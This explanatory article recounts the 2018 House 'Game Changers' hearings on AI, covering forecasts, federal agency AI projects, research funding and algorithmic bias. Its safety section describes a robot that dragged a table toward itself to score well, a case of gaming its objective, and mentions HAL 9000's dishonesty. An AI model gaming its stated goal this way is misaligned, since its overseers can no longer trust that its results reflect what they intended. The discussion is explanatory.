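# The 2018 "Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence" hearings of the House Oversight Committee

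## The three hearings, their witnesses and the technology they described

"Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence" was a series of three hearings that a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held between February and April 2018. Twelve witnesses from companies, universities, nonprofits and federal agencies told members of Congress what artificial intelligence (AI) could do, how the government might use it and what problems it might cause. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the hearings, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party). That September, the two published their joint conclusions in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). Congress had given AI little time before their hearings. They counted six hearings on the subject to date, including their own three.

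The Subcommittee on Information Technology, which held the hearings, was part of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which examines how federal agencies spend money and carry out the law. An oversight hearing puts sworn testimony on the public record and puts pressure on agencies mostly through publicity. It cannot change a law, set a budget or order a company to do anything, and a bill on privacy or research funding would have gone to other committees. The committee regularly graded how agencies managed information technology in its FITARA scorecard, and Hurd used the first hearing to tell their technology chiefs to expect questions about AI.

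Hurd, who has a computer science degree, wanted the series to provide "a clear idea of what it takes" for the United States to stay ahead in AI, according to the official transcript, the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's *Game Changers* (2018), which continues in Part II and Part III. He also wanted to educate Congress. At the last session, a week after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified on Capitol Hill, Hurd said that many colleagues in both chambers did not know basic things about social media, let alone AI. He had also asked people around the Capitol what they thought of AI, and was shocked by how many feared it.

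The hearings followed the usual format. Witnesses took an oath, spoke for five minutes each in addition to submitting a longer written statement, and then answered questions from the members present. The record stayed open for two weeks for further questions. The three sessions lasted about four and a quarter hours in total.

| Hearing | Witness | Post in 2018 | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14: the state of the technology | Amir Khosrowshahi | Chief technology officer, Intel's AI products group | Intel sells computer chips for AI |
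| | Charles Isbell | Executive associate dean of computing, Georgia Tech | Universities train AI researchers and depend on federal grants |
| | Oren Etzioni | Chief executive, Allen Institute for AI | A nonprofit laboratory that recruits worldwide |
| | Ian Buck | Vice president, Nvidia | Nvidia sells the processors on which developers train AI |
| March 7: AI in the federal government | John Everett | Deputy director of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Funds military research |
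| | Keith Nakasone | Deputy assistant commissioner, General Services Administration | Arranges technology contracts for other agencies |
| | James Kurose | Assistant director, National Science Foundation | Funds university research |
| | Douglas Maughan | Cybersecurity division director, Department of Homeland Security's research arm | Funds and tests security tools |
| April 18: public policy | Gary Shapiro | President, Consumer Technology Association | Speaks for 2,200 companies |
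| | Jack Clark | Strategy and communications director, OpenAI | A laboratory that builds advanced AI |
| | Terah Lyons | Executive director, Partnership on AI | A nonprofit that large technology companies founded with academic and civil-society groups |
| | Ben Buchanan | Postdoctoral fellow, Harvard's Belfer Center | An academic who studies AI and cyber operations |

Intel and Nvidia asked for more research money and more open government data, both of which would also help them sell chips. Nobody on the three panels came from a trade union or a civil rights group. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sent the subcommittee its concerns in a letter dated the day after the last session. Buchanan had the least commercial interest of the witnesses, and by September he had become an assistant teaching professor at Georgetown University.

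The 2018 report on the hearings is 15 pages long. Hurd and Kelly based it on the testimony, staff meetings with outside experts, and published studies. They began with American leadership in AI, then discussed four challenges (workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use), and ended with how the government should respond. Their main recommendation was more federal spending on research. They also called AI "an immature technology", a judgment they took from the witnesses.

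### What the witnesses meant by AI

At the first hearing, Isbell said his favorite definition of AI was getting real computers to behave like the ones in films. Everett gave the subcommittee a more useful account, which divided the history of AI into two waves.

In the first wave, which began in the 1950s, programmers wrote down knowledge as explicit rules. An "expert system" for diagnosing infectious diseases might hold hundreds of rules such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this organism". One early system that DARPA funded rivaled human performance at the task. But every rule has exceptions, which need their own rules, and in many fields writing them all down proved impractical.

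The second wave, from the 1990s, was machine learning, in which developers build a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Its most successful form is the neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose design loosely follows the brain. A developer feeds in training data, such as photographs labeled "car" or "truck", and a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Buck said that recognizing vehicles accurately required about 100 million data points and images. Training would take months on ordinary processors, Buck said, but took about a day on Nvidia's.

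Neural networks were already old by 2018, and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who sat in on the first hearing, wanted to know what threshold the field had crossed since the 1990s. He had worked at MIT's AI laboratory in that decade, on hardware, "because the software problem was too hard". Khosrowshahi named three changes: computing power, data and algorithms. The algorithms had changed least, he said, and might still look familiar to Massie. Computers had become far more powerful, and the internet, phones and cheap sensors had produced more data than any laboratory of the 1990s could have collected. Two months later, Buchanan named the same three changes to the subcommittee and advised its members to concentrate on data, because the policy problems lay there.

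Machine learning had so far produced narrow AI, systems that each do one defined task, such as recognizing speech or classifying images. General AI would apply what it learned in one setting to another, as people do, and according to Kurose would eventually grasp intent and meaning. No witness thought it was close. Etzioni said engineers more or less started from scratch each time they built a narrow system, whether for medicine or for driving, with millions of new examples and a new design that somebody had to set up by hand.

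### The forecasts

Massie also asked the first panel how many years it would take AI to pass the Turing test. In this test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the questioner cannot reliably tell which is which. Khosrowshahi answered "Twenty-plus". Isbell joked that it would happen the day after he died. Buck compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and, when Massie pressed for a number, said "decades".

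Etzioni told the subcommittee that the test as Turing set it up was "kind of a test of human gullibility", and that machines would pass it much sooner than the others had said. Etzioni put true human-level intelligence at "20, 25 years and beyond", or effectively beyond the foreseeable future.

A machine passed the Turing test seven years later. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, had come close in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported that its best version passed in 49.7% of games in a public online test, while human participants passed in 66%. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's three-party design and recruited 284 undergraduates and paid online workers, who played 1,023 games. Each questioner chatted for up to five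 minutes with a person and a program side by side, then said which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, questioners picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

Khosrowshahi's estimate was at least thirteen years too long, and Buck's "decades" was off by a similar amount. Etzioni had the timing right. Whether the questioners were gullible is harder to judge. As a check on them, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s. It fooled them 23% of the time, which suggests some gullibility, though they identified it correctly in about three games out of four. Many who chose ELIZA thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which is poor reasoning but not quite credulity. Each game also set the program against a live person, so GPT-4.5 had to seem more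 human than that person to win.

Etzioni's underlying point, that passing would not demonstrate intelligence, has held up better. Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. GPT-4.5 did well when instructed to play a laconic 19-year-old who was into internet culture and never ended a sentence with a period. Without those instructions, its score fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness. They also note that longer conversations, expert questioners or rewards for a correct verdict might make it harder to pass.

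Witnesses described several human abilities that AI systems lacked. When Hurd asked for an example of basic research that companies would not do, Etzioni answered "Common sense" and, misspeaking, gave "that a finger has five hands" as an example of what every person knows and no machine does. Etzioni argued that programs could not really understand language without a vast stock of such facts, as anyone could confirm by talking to Alexa or Siri. Everett told the subcommittee that people are so good at commonsense reasoning that it is hard even to describe. Everett added that a person can learn from a single example, whereas AI systems needed terabytes of data, and suggested that people might one day remember the period as "the era of incredibly inefficient machine learning". Kurose compared AI with an 18-month-old child, who can use what it learns in one place in another and can read other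 people's intentions.

AI soon overcame the limits with language that the witnesses described, but not in the way they expected. Everett thought the next wave of AI would combine handwritten knowledge with machine learning. Khosrowshahi guaranteed that in five years the leading technique would be something other than neural networks. Large language models such as GPT-4.5 are neural networks that learn from the statistics of enormous amounts of text and from feedback on their answers. They use the approach of Everett's second wave of AI on a much larger scale.

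Such models can also work across many tasks without being retrained by hand for each one, which Etzioni said would deserve a major prize. In the Turing-test experiment, a page of written instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5 play a bored teenager. Everett's complaint about efficiency still applies to training. A finished model can pick up a new task from a sentence or two, but its developers train it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

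Etzioni's forecast of 20 to 25 years for human-level intelligence runs out between 2038 and 2043, and Lyons, at the third hearing, also thought general AI was "probably decades" away, so it is too early to prove either wrong. The best available gauge of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models were still improving fast at work relevant to AI research and getting harder to measure. The original chart showed task length doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and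 shows some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

AI models have a weaker record on tasks where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

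The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of when AI can replace an employee. It is a weaker objection to the measurement itself, which uses a 50% success rate and a defined set of tasks. It hardly affects the comparison with 2018, when the witnesses were discussing systems that needed rebuilding for every new job.

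Whether general AI has arrived depends on how it is defined. Hurd and Kelly defined it as a system that can accomplish more than one task and move between tasks by reasoning. Such systems now exist, decades earlier than expected. Etzioni meant something more demanding, and results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that models do not yet achieve it. Still, "beyond the foreseeable future" no longer seems a reasonable description of how far off it is.

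### The little they said about safety

AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, took up only a few minutes of the three hearings. The first panel mostly dismissed it. Etzioni said that AI "is a tool" and would not take over or make decisions for people, provided they did not rubber-stamp what it told them. At the second hearing, Everett agreed that talk of machines thinking for themselves was very far from the truth.

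This was a fair description of AI in 2018, but it fits 2026 less well, now that METR measures the length of tasks models can complete by themselves. The argument also depended heavily on Etzioni's proviso, because AI remains a tool only while somebody checks its output, and checking gets harder as the work gets longer.

Buchanan took AI safety more seriously. He told the subcommittee that the phrase brings the Terminator films to mind, but that the real problem was subtler and the risk "still quite severe". He said researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of the work they could do on it. Clark, answering a question from Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said that OpenAI and Google's DeepMind both had dedicated safety teams, and that developers had a responsibility to advance safety in step with capability. Issa later played the committee a recording of HAL 9000, the murderous computer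 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, being shut down, and said that HAL could hold a conversation but did not have to answer honestly.

Near the end of the last hearing, Hurd asked about "pre-crime", the use of algorithms to predict who will offend. Clark replied with a story about a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach towards a water bottle on a table. OpenAI expected the robot to eventually grab the bottle and pick it up, but it learned to grab the table and pull it towards itself instead.

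The robot had not malfunctioned. Such a system learns by trial and error, and training reinforces whatever raises its score on a stated goal, which engineers call the objective function. Clark did not give the formula, but suppose the score rose as the distance between hand and bottle shrank. The robot could then score well by lifting the bottle or by dragging the table, and if dragging was easier to discover, it would learn to do that. The engineers wanted it to pick up the bottle and leave the table alone, but they had left the second part out of the goal because no person would need to be told. The common sense that Etzioni described as missing from AI was here missing from the goal, so making the robot better at pursuing that goal would not supply it.

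Clark had nearly made the same mistake earlier that afternoon. Hurd asked how to judge a competition to reduce Medicare overpayments. Clark warned that an AI system will "mindlessly work towards" a badly chosen goal, then suggested scoring entrants on how quickly a person moved through the system. Clark could not think of anything too bad that would result, but advised measuring and analyzing before setting the goal. The advice was sound, because a program could score well on speed by immediately rejecting every claim.

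Clark worried that nobody would notice when a pre-crime system went wrong, because its output was a score attached to a person, whereas anyone in a laboratory can see the table move. The system might be making "completely bananas decisions", and the authorities would find out only after acting on somebody's life. Hurd and Kelly left the robot out of the 2018 report. They called for agreed standards for measuring the safety of AI products, but the danger they gave a heading was malicious use, meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm.

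## How federal agencies used AI and what they lacked

Hurd opened the second hearing, on March 7, by saying he wanted AI to make every dealing a person has with a federal agency faster, cheaper and more secure. Caseworkers in his office spent their days helping frustrated constituents get veterans' benefits or Social Security, and he thought AI could speed up the answers or prevent some of the problems. He admitted to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that he had started out "prepared to see not much use of AI" in government, but he expected the four officials in front of him to show otherwise.

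Witnesses at the hearings described many experiments, but the agencies that pay veterans' benefits and Social Security had no witness there. Most of the projects dealt with the government's own paperwork or with security.

### The projects

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, had built a tool to check solicitations, the public notices in which agencies invite companies to bid. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act obliges agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and solicitations are supposed to require it. GSA staff read about 1% of a decade's solicitations by hand and found adequate accessibility wording in only 10% of them, according to Nextgov's *GSA Testing Tool to Ensure Tech Projects Meet Accessibility Rules* (2019). Marina Fox, who led the project, said in Federal News Network's *How GSA uses AI to keep agencies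 on the right side* that at least 500 new notices appeared every day on one government website alone.

The tool collected the text of notices on that site and picked out those for information technology. A machine-learning model then predicted whether each one complied, and the system alerted the responsible staff to apparent failures so they could correct them. In a written statement to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology, Nakasone said an independent review had found the predictions 95% accurate.

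That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 10% of notices have adequate wording, a program that marked every notice as a failure would be right 90% of the time. On 1,000 notices, that program would make 100 mistakes and GSA's tool would make 50. Halving the errors is useful, but an agency would also need to know how many bad notices the tool passed and how many good ones it flagged. Nakasone gave neither number. GSA planned to put the tool into regular use in the spring of 2018. Nextgov reported that GSA was still testing it a year later and expected to give agencies access by September 2019.

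The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research, was testing AI to help choose the outside experts who review each research proposal. NSF staff had always picked these reviewers by hand. In a pilot in two NSF divisions, software analyzed the text of the proposals and suggested reviewers using clustering, which groups similar documents. Kurose's written statement to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology described this as automating the selection. In person, he said more cautiously that the software helped program managers choose and was no "magic press-the-button-and-get-the-answer-out". The pilot had only begun that fiscal year, and he claimed no results for it.

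Maughan told the subcommittee that his part of the Department of Homeland Security had developed a machine-learning engine that blocked more than 120,000 calls a month, including robocalls. The same technology could protect 911 centers from attackers who flood their lines. According to his written testimony (Maughan, 2018), the engine was running as a demonstration at a large US bank whose contact center handled close to 11 million calls a week. It applied the bank's rules to incoming calls and stopped harassment, robocalls and suspected fraud. It also stopped two or three attacks a month in which computers dialed toll-free numbers to collect a share of the connection charges.

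By those figures, the engine blocked roughly one call in 400. Maughan did not say how many of the blocked callers were genuine customers. A bank can tolerate wrongly blocking a few customers, but a 911 center would need to know how often that happens before it installed a similar system.

None of these three systems was yet a working tool inside a federal agency. Customs and Border Protection did have a working tool, the Global Travel Assessment System, which it offers free to foreign governments for screening air passengers, but that system compared travelers with watch lists and each country's own risk rules. Homeland Security was paying startups to add machine learning to it, and Maughan said some AI features were starting to appear. GSA was piloting "robotic process automation", software that does repetitive clerical tasks such as checking a vendor's offer against government databases.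 Hurd and Kelly later used this pilot as an example of what AI could do for the economy, although Nakasone had described it as groundwork for AI.

The witnesses also mentioned successes in research that the government had paid for. With NSF money, a team at Johns Hopkins University used the records of more than 16,000 patients to find 27 routine measurements that predict septic shock, a deadly reaction to infection. Its program was right 85% of the time, usually before any organ was harmed. A Stanford team taught computers to judge breast cancer from images of tissue, and researchers in Texas used city cameras in Austin to find places where cars and pedestrians came dangerously close. These projects were good evidence for the value of research grants, but they did not show that agencies could run AI themselves.

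### Advice on getting ready

Hurd wanted a question to ask agencies' technology chiefs, and he asked Nakasone to complete it: "Are you using--fill in the blank." Nakasone suggested asking which emerging technologies they were using to modernize, but did not name a specific one.

Everett thought that agencies should first understand their problem and then work back to whether AI could solve it, rather than start with the technology. He said there was a temptation to think of AI as magic. He also thought agencies should count the cost over a system's whole life. GSA's tool shows why, since a model that has learned one set of purchasing rules needs retraining when the rules change. Maughan agreed with the general approach, saying that people in the field asked him for "a new widget" and did not care whether it contained AI.

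In February, Buck had told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that every major agency needed to invest in AI. This puts the technology first, and it would have suited Nvidia, his employer. He gave sounder advice on how to begin, which was to start with small, useful pilot projects that relied on published methods and then share what worked. His example was the Pentagon's Project Maven, in which software analyzed reconnaissance video so that airmen did not have to stare at screens for eight hours a day. But projects can get stuck at the pilot stage, as GSA's tool did for at least a year longer than planned.

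Isbell distinguished between tasks like recognizing faces, where an agency could install AI much as it had once installed telephones, and decisions that software would share with an expert, such as an intelligence analyst. The second kind was hard because designers had to learn the expert's job, and people are "terrible at telling you what it is that they do". Designers would have to watch the experts work, model what they did, show them the result and repeat the process. An agency therefore could not simply buy such a system from GSA's main technology catalog, and would have to spare its most experienced people to help develop it.

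People who needed this kind of advice had no obvious way to get it. When Hurd asked how someone at the Census Bureau would learn about NSF's reviewer software, Kurose offered to put them in touch with the staff working on it. GSA did run a network of more than 2,000 government managers interested in new technology, and 89 agencies took part in its AI program.

The companies mainly requested federal data. When the witnesses were asked which datasets they wanted, Isbell said "All of them", Khosrowshahi said he would start with weather records, and Etzioni asked for taxpayer-funded research articles that journals kept behind paywalls. Buck most wanted health data, though he accepted that it was sensitive. GSA's public website, Data.gov, had grown from 47 datasets in 2009 to more than 230,000. But Buck warned that much of the government's data was unstructured, and that somebody would have to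 collect, clean and label it before a machine could learn from it. He thought the government needed a data policy alongside any AI policy.

Skilled people were scarcer than data. Isbell said that schools could not find enough computing teachers in time even with unlimited money, and that technology would have to let one teacher reach 10,000 students instead of 40. Etzioni's children had attended expensive private schools in Seattle where the "tech" class covered the features of PowerPoint, because the teacher could not program. Kurose reported that more than 50,000 students had taken a new national high-school computer science exam in 2017, after nearly a decade of NSF support. Of those students, 30% were female, compared with 25% for the older exam.

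Immigration could fill the gap sooner. Etzioni's institute had 80 people from all over the world, and he urged Congress to keep welcoming people like them. Kelly accused the Trump administration of hostility to immigrants and cited a newspaper report that Google was opening AI centers in Canada because of US policy. When she asked the officials how much American AI depended on people educated abroad, none could give a figure.

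### The argument over research money

Kelly also used the March hearing to attack the president's budget request for fiscal 2019. She said it would cut research and development outside the Defense Department by 21.2% and give NSF almost 29% less than it had spent in 2017. *Lawmakers Worry the U.S. is Losing Its Edge in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a news story reprinted by Kelly's office, put the first cut at over 19% and NSF's at about a third. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the panel that NSF faced a cut of about $9 billion, which was impossible because the whole request for NSF was $7.5 billion.

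Kurose said that total included an addendum to the budget and matched what Congress had provided for 2017, so by the day of the hearing the administration was proposing to hold NSF's budget level. Kelly's 29% would imply a request of about $5.3 billion, so she was probably quoting the figure from before the addendum.

Kurose provided the best evidence that more money would be useful. His agency, NSF, spent about $122 million on core AI research in 2017. It had turned away another $174 million in AI proposals that reviewers rated competitive or highly competitive, so it could have more than doubled its AI program without funding any that reviewers thought weak. NSF stood to gain from a larger budget, but outside experts had rated the proposals. NSF also provided 83% of federal money for basic computer science at universities, so researchers it rejected had few other places in government to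 apply.

The other officials said less, which is unsurprising because they worked for the president. Everett said that DARPA supported its budget request and could move money quickly to new priorities because about a quarter of its programs ended each year. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, joked that the panel should all agree the budget was perfect so that nobody had to "demonstrate any further loyalty". He then had Everett confirm that the internet, GPS and drones had begun as federal research. Connolly feared that a cut might deprive the country of the next such invention without anyone ever knowing. His examples are impressive, but they are all successes, so they don't show what an average research dollar buys.

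Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, asked whether any of the witnesses would turn down a bushel basket full of cash, and none would. He argued that agencies always want more money, and that members who favored research over highways, for example, should say what they would cut or tax to pay for it, but no one at the hearing did. Kelly had asked the first panel how much the government should spend. Etzioni said "much more than China" and then admitted that he did not know exactly what China spent.

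The comparison with China rested mainly on a forecast by the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, that China would pass the United States in research spending by the end of 2018. Hurd and Kelly repeated the forecast in the 2018 report. The forecast covered all research, not just AI, and it was wrong about the date. By the board's later count, the United States still spent more in 2019, about $656 billion compared with about $526 billion for China.

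### What Congress did next

In the 2018 report, Hurd and Kelly called for "a steady increase" in federal research spending and named seven agencies that should receive it, but they gave no amount. They also wanted a prize competition modeled on DARPA's races for driverless cars. No vehicle got further than 7.5 miles in the first race, but five completed a 132-mile course eighteen months later.

Congress did not make the cuts that Kelly feared, and gave NSF about $8.1 billion for 2019. In 2025, the president proposed a larger cut, requesting $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, less than half of what NSF was receiving. Congress provided $8.75 billion, about 17% more than in 2017. Prices had risen by around 30%, however, so NSF's total budget could fund less research than when Hurd and Kelly asked for steady growth.

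The 2018 report urged the Senate to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which makes non-sensitive federal data public by default in a form computers can read. The act became law in January 2019, but the hearings deserve limited credit because the House had passed the bill unanimously before they began. The White House budget office did not issue its main guidance on how agencies should carry out the law until January 2025.

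Hurd had expected to raise AI in round six of the FITARA scorecard, which came out in May 2018, but neither that edition nor the December one graded agencies on AI. The House Oversight Committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018), the May edition, graded 24 agencies on areas such as data centers, software licenses and how candidly they reported risky projects. The House Oversight Committee's *OGR Biannual Scorecard* (2018) was the December edition. Members could still ask about AI at a hearing, which is all Hurd had strictly promised. The committee's staff chose areas to grade in which a major law set requirements and agencies regularly published data, and in 2018 AI had no such law or data.

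The May scorecard also shows that many agencies were far from ready for AI. To earn a C for software licenses, an agency needed only a complete and current list of its licenses, but 14 of the 24 agencies failed.

Six years later, Connolly said that lawmakers might add a scorecard category on agencies' early use of AI, GovExec (2024) reported. He thought that Congress might first want to track how agencies recruited, trained and kept AI staff, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. FedScoop's *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the government was shutting down the public IT Dashboard, which had supplied data for two of the 2018 grades.

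The AI in Government Act became law in December 2020. It set up a center at GSA to help agencies adopt AI and gave the budget office about nine months to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use it. The guidance had still not appeared in September 2023. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who then chaired the successor to Hurd's subcommittee, complained that it was "more than two years late", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023). The budget office issued the guidance in March 2024.

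In 2020, Hurd and Kelly introduced a resolution on the principles that should guide a national AI strategy. The House passed it that December, shortly before Hurd left Congress. The resolution expressed the House's opinion but did not require any agency to act.

### Federal AI in 2025 and 2026

Agencies now use far more AI than Hurd found in 2018. Their reported uses more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The public lists also omit many uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses in June 2025, but 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

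Some of the money for larger systems is coming from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was created by a 2017 law that Hurd sponsored. *New TMF investments* (K. Sophie Will, 2026) reports that the fund put $83 million into four projects at the State, Agriculture and Transportation departments in October 2026. The projects include agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

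Agencies still find it awkward to buy AI. GAO told them to collect and apply lessons from their earlier purchases, much as Buck had advised them to share the results of their pilots. GSA did not issue a standard contract clause for AI until the fall of 2026. K. Sophie Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that companies and other interested parties had waited a long time for the clause, and that some were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

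Auditors keep finding the shortages of skills and orderly data that witnesses described in 2018. GAO told the IRS to address gaps in its AI skills and in the quality of its information. The Treasury's inspector general for taxes found that the IRS kept inconsistent records of how it checked the data behind its "high-impact" AI, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). The government uses that term for AI uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Another inspector general told the Small Business Administration to set up an AI governance board and improve how it classifies its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

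AI systems classified as high-impact get closer scrutiny. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That reading is lenient, because a wrong assessment can keep an applicant from getting a job.

Kurose had told the subcommittee that "in the end it needs to be people making decisions", with software to help them. Having people make the decisions takes staff, and in October 2026 a technology official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, K. Sophie Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026).

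## Bias, transparency and privacy

Kelly opened the first hearing by telling the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that AI systems trained on skewed data would probably make skewed decisions. She argued that a diverse workforce would be more likely to notice the skew and find better data, but that the industry did not have one. She added that outsiders could not find the fault when companies kept their algorithms secret. Banks, benefit offices and courts were already using such systems to help decide who got a loan, public benefits or release from jail.

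Kelly said that women made up about 18% of computer science graduates but only 11% of computer science engineers, and that African Americans and Hispanics made up 27% of the population but held 11% of jobs in the technology sector. As evidence on secret algorithms, she cited a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, into software that predicts which defendants will commit another crime.

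### How bias gets into a system

Buck told Kelly that there was "nothing biased about AI in itself as a technique". He thought the bias came from the data, and that a good data scientist would keep looking until they found it. He recommended that developers record each step of their work so they could trace a wrong answer to its cause.

Isbell thought bias could enter earlier, through the questions researchers ask and the problems they choose. When he was at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1990s, a friend told him he was breaking all of their face recognition software. The researchers had built it with pictures of people who had "significantly less melanin than I have". They worked around "the problem of me", published their papers and later made better algorithms. At the third hearing, Lyons added that bias shows up in outcomes, when a system does the most harm to people who had no part in building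 it.

Much the same thing happened at MIT two decades later, when face software did not detect Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher, until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades*, published the same month that Isbell testified, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that classify faces as male or female. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released better versions within a year.

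Both stories support Kelly's claim that it matters who is involved. They also suggest that testing can find many of the problems once somebody knows what to test for. Clark recommended that a city installing speech recognition on its public information line test it on the least represented groups of residents, which would almost always reveal something to improve. An agency can run such tests right away, whereas changing who studies computing takes many years.

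In their 2018 report's discussion of bias, Hurd and Kelly made no recommendation about workforce diversity. Nakasone had testified that 33% of GSA's technology staff were women and 39% belonged to minorities, well above the industry figures Kelly gave. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programs.

### Etzioni's hungry judges

Etzioni agreed that bias was a real problem but asked what people were comparing AI with. He said that human decision-makers are "often racist, they're often sexist", and that anyone who insisted on bias-free technology would fail. The goal, he argued, should be systems better than what exists now. As an example, he said that judges rule more harshly when they are hungry. In *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018), he suggested that AI could tell a judge it was time for a snack.

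The claim comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues. The boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none just before a meal break, and about 65% again after it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last, and that those prisoners usually did worse. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that judges could produce much of the drop by not starting long cases right before lunch, because favorable rulings took longer. Hunger may have some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the drop in the study.

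Etzioni's question was still a good one, and better evidence existed. A month before he testified, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had published an experiment using defendants from ProPublica's data. They gave people recruited online a short description of each defendant and asked whether that person would reoffend. The average participant was right about 63% of the time, compared with 65% for the software. Both wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were not judges, and the software had a larger lead in later experiments that gave people no feedback on their guesses. But on this evidence, replacing human guesses with the software would not have removed the bias.

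Machine learning could make bias worse, as Etzioni acknowledged in writing. It looks for general patterns, so if lenders had turned down one group somewhat more often than another, a system trained on their decisions might turn that group down more often still. He said that this problem had a technical answer, and that a researcher at his institute had just won a best-paper award for working on it. A popular program can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of courtrooms, whereas a prejudiced judge affects only one.

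### What counts as bias

Hurd asked the third panel how to detect bias. Buchanan replied that much of the work "is first work in defining bias". He thought most people would call a system biased if it disproportionately affected a racial group, a gender or a social class. In the ProPublica case, whether the system counts as biased depends on the definition used.

The software, COMPAS, was made by the company Northpointe and rates defendants' risk from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. It counted any score above "low" as a prediction of another arrest. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as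 low risk. The first comparison is what Kelly meant when she said that African Americans were "twice as likely" to be wrongly labeled.

Northpointe replied that a warning was about equally reliable for both groups. It was right for 63% of the Black defendants who received one and 59% of the white defendants. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy a judge but would look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

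Both sets of figures can be true at once. Suppose, for example, that 50% of group A and 40% of group B will reoffend, and that a tool identifies reoffenders equally well in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |
| Warnings that are right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

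The tool is fair by Northpointe's standard because 60% of its warnings are right in each group, but unfair by ProPublica's because people who would not reoffend are about one and a half times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. This difference can arise without anyone building prejudice into the tool. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool issues more warnings there, and the 40% that are wrong fall on a smaller number of people who would not reoffend.

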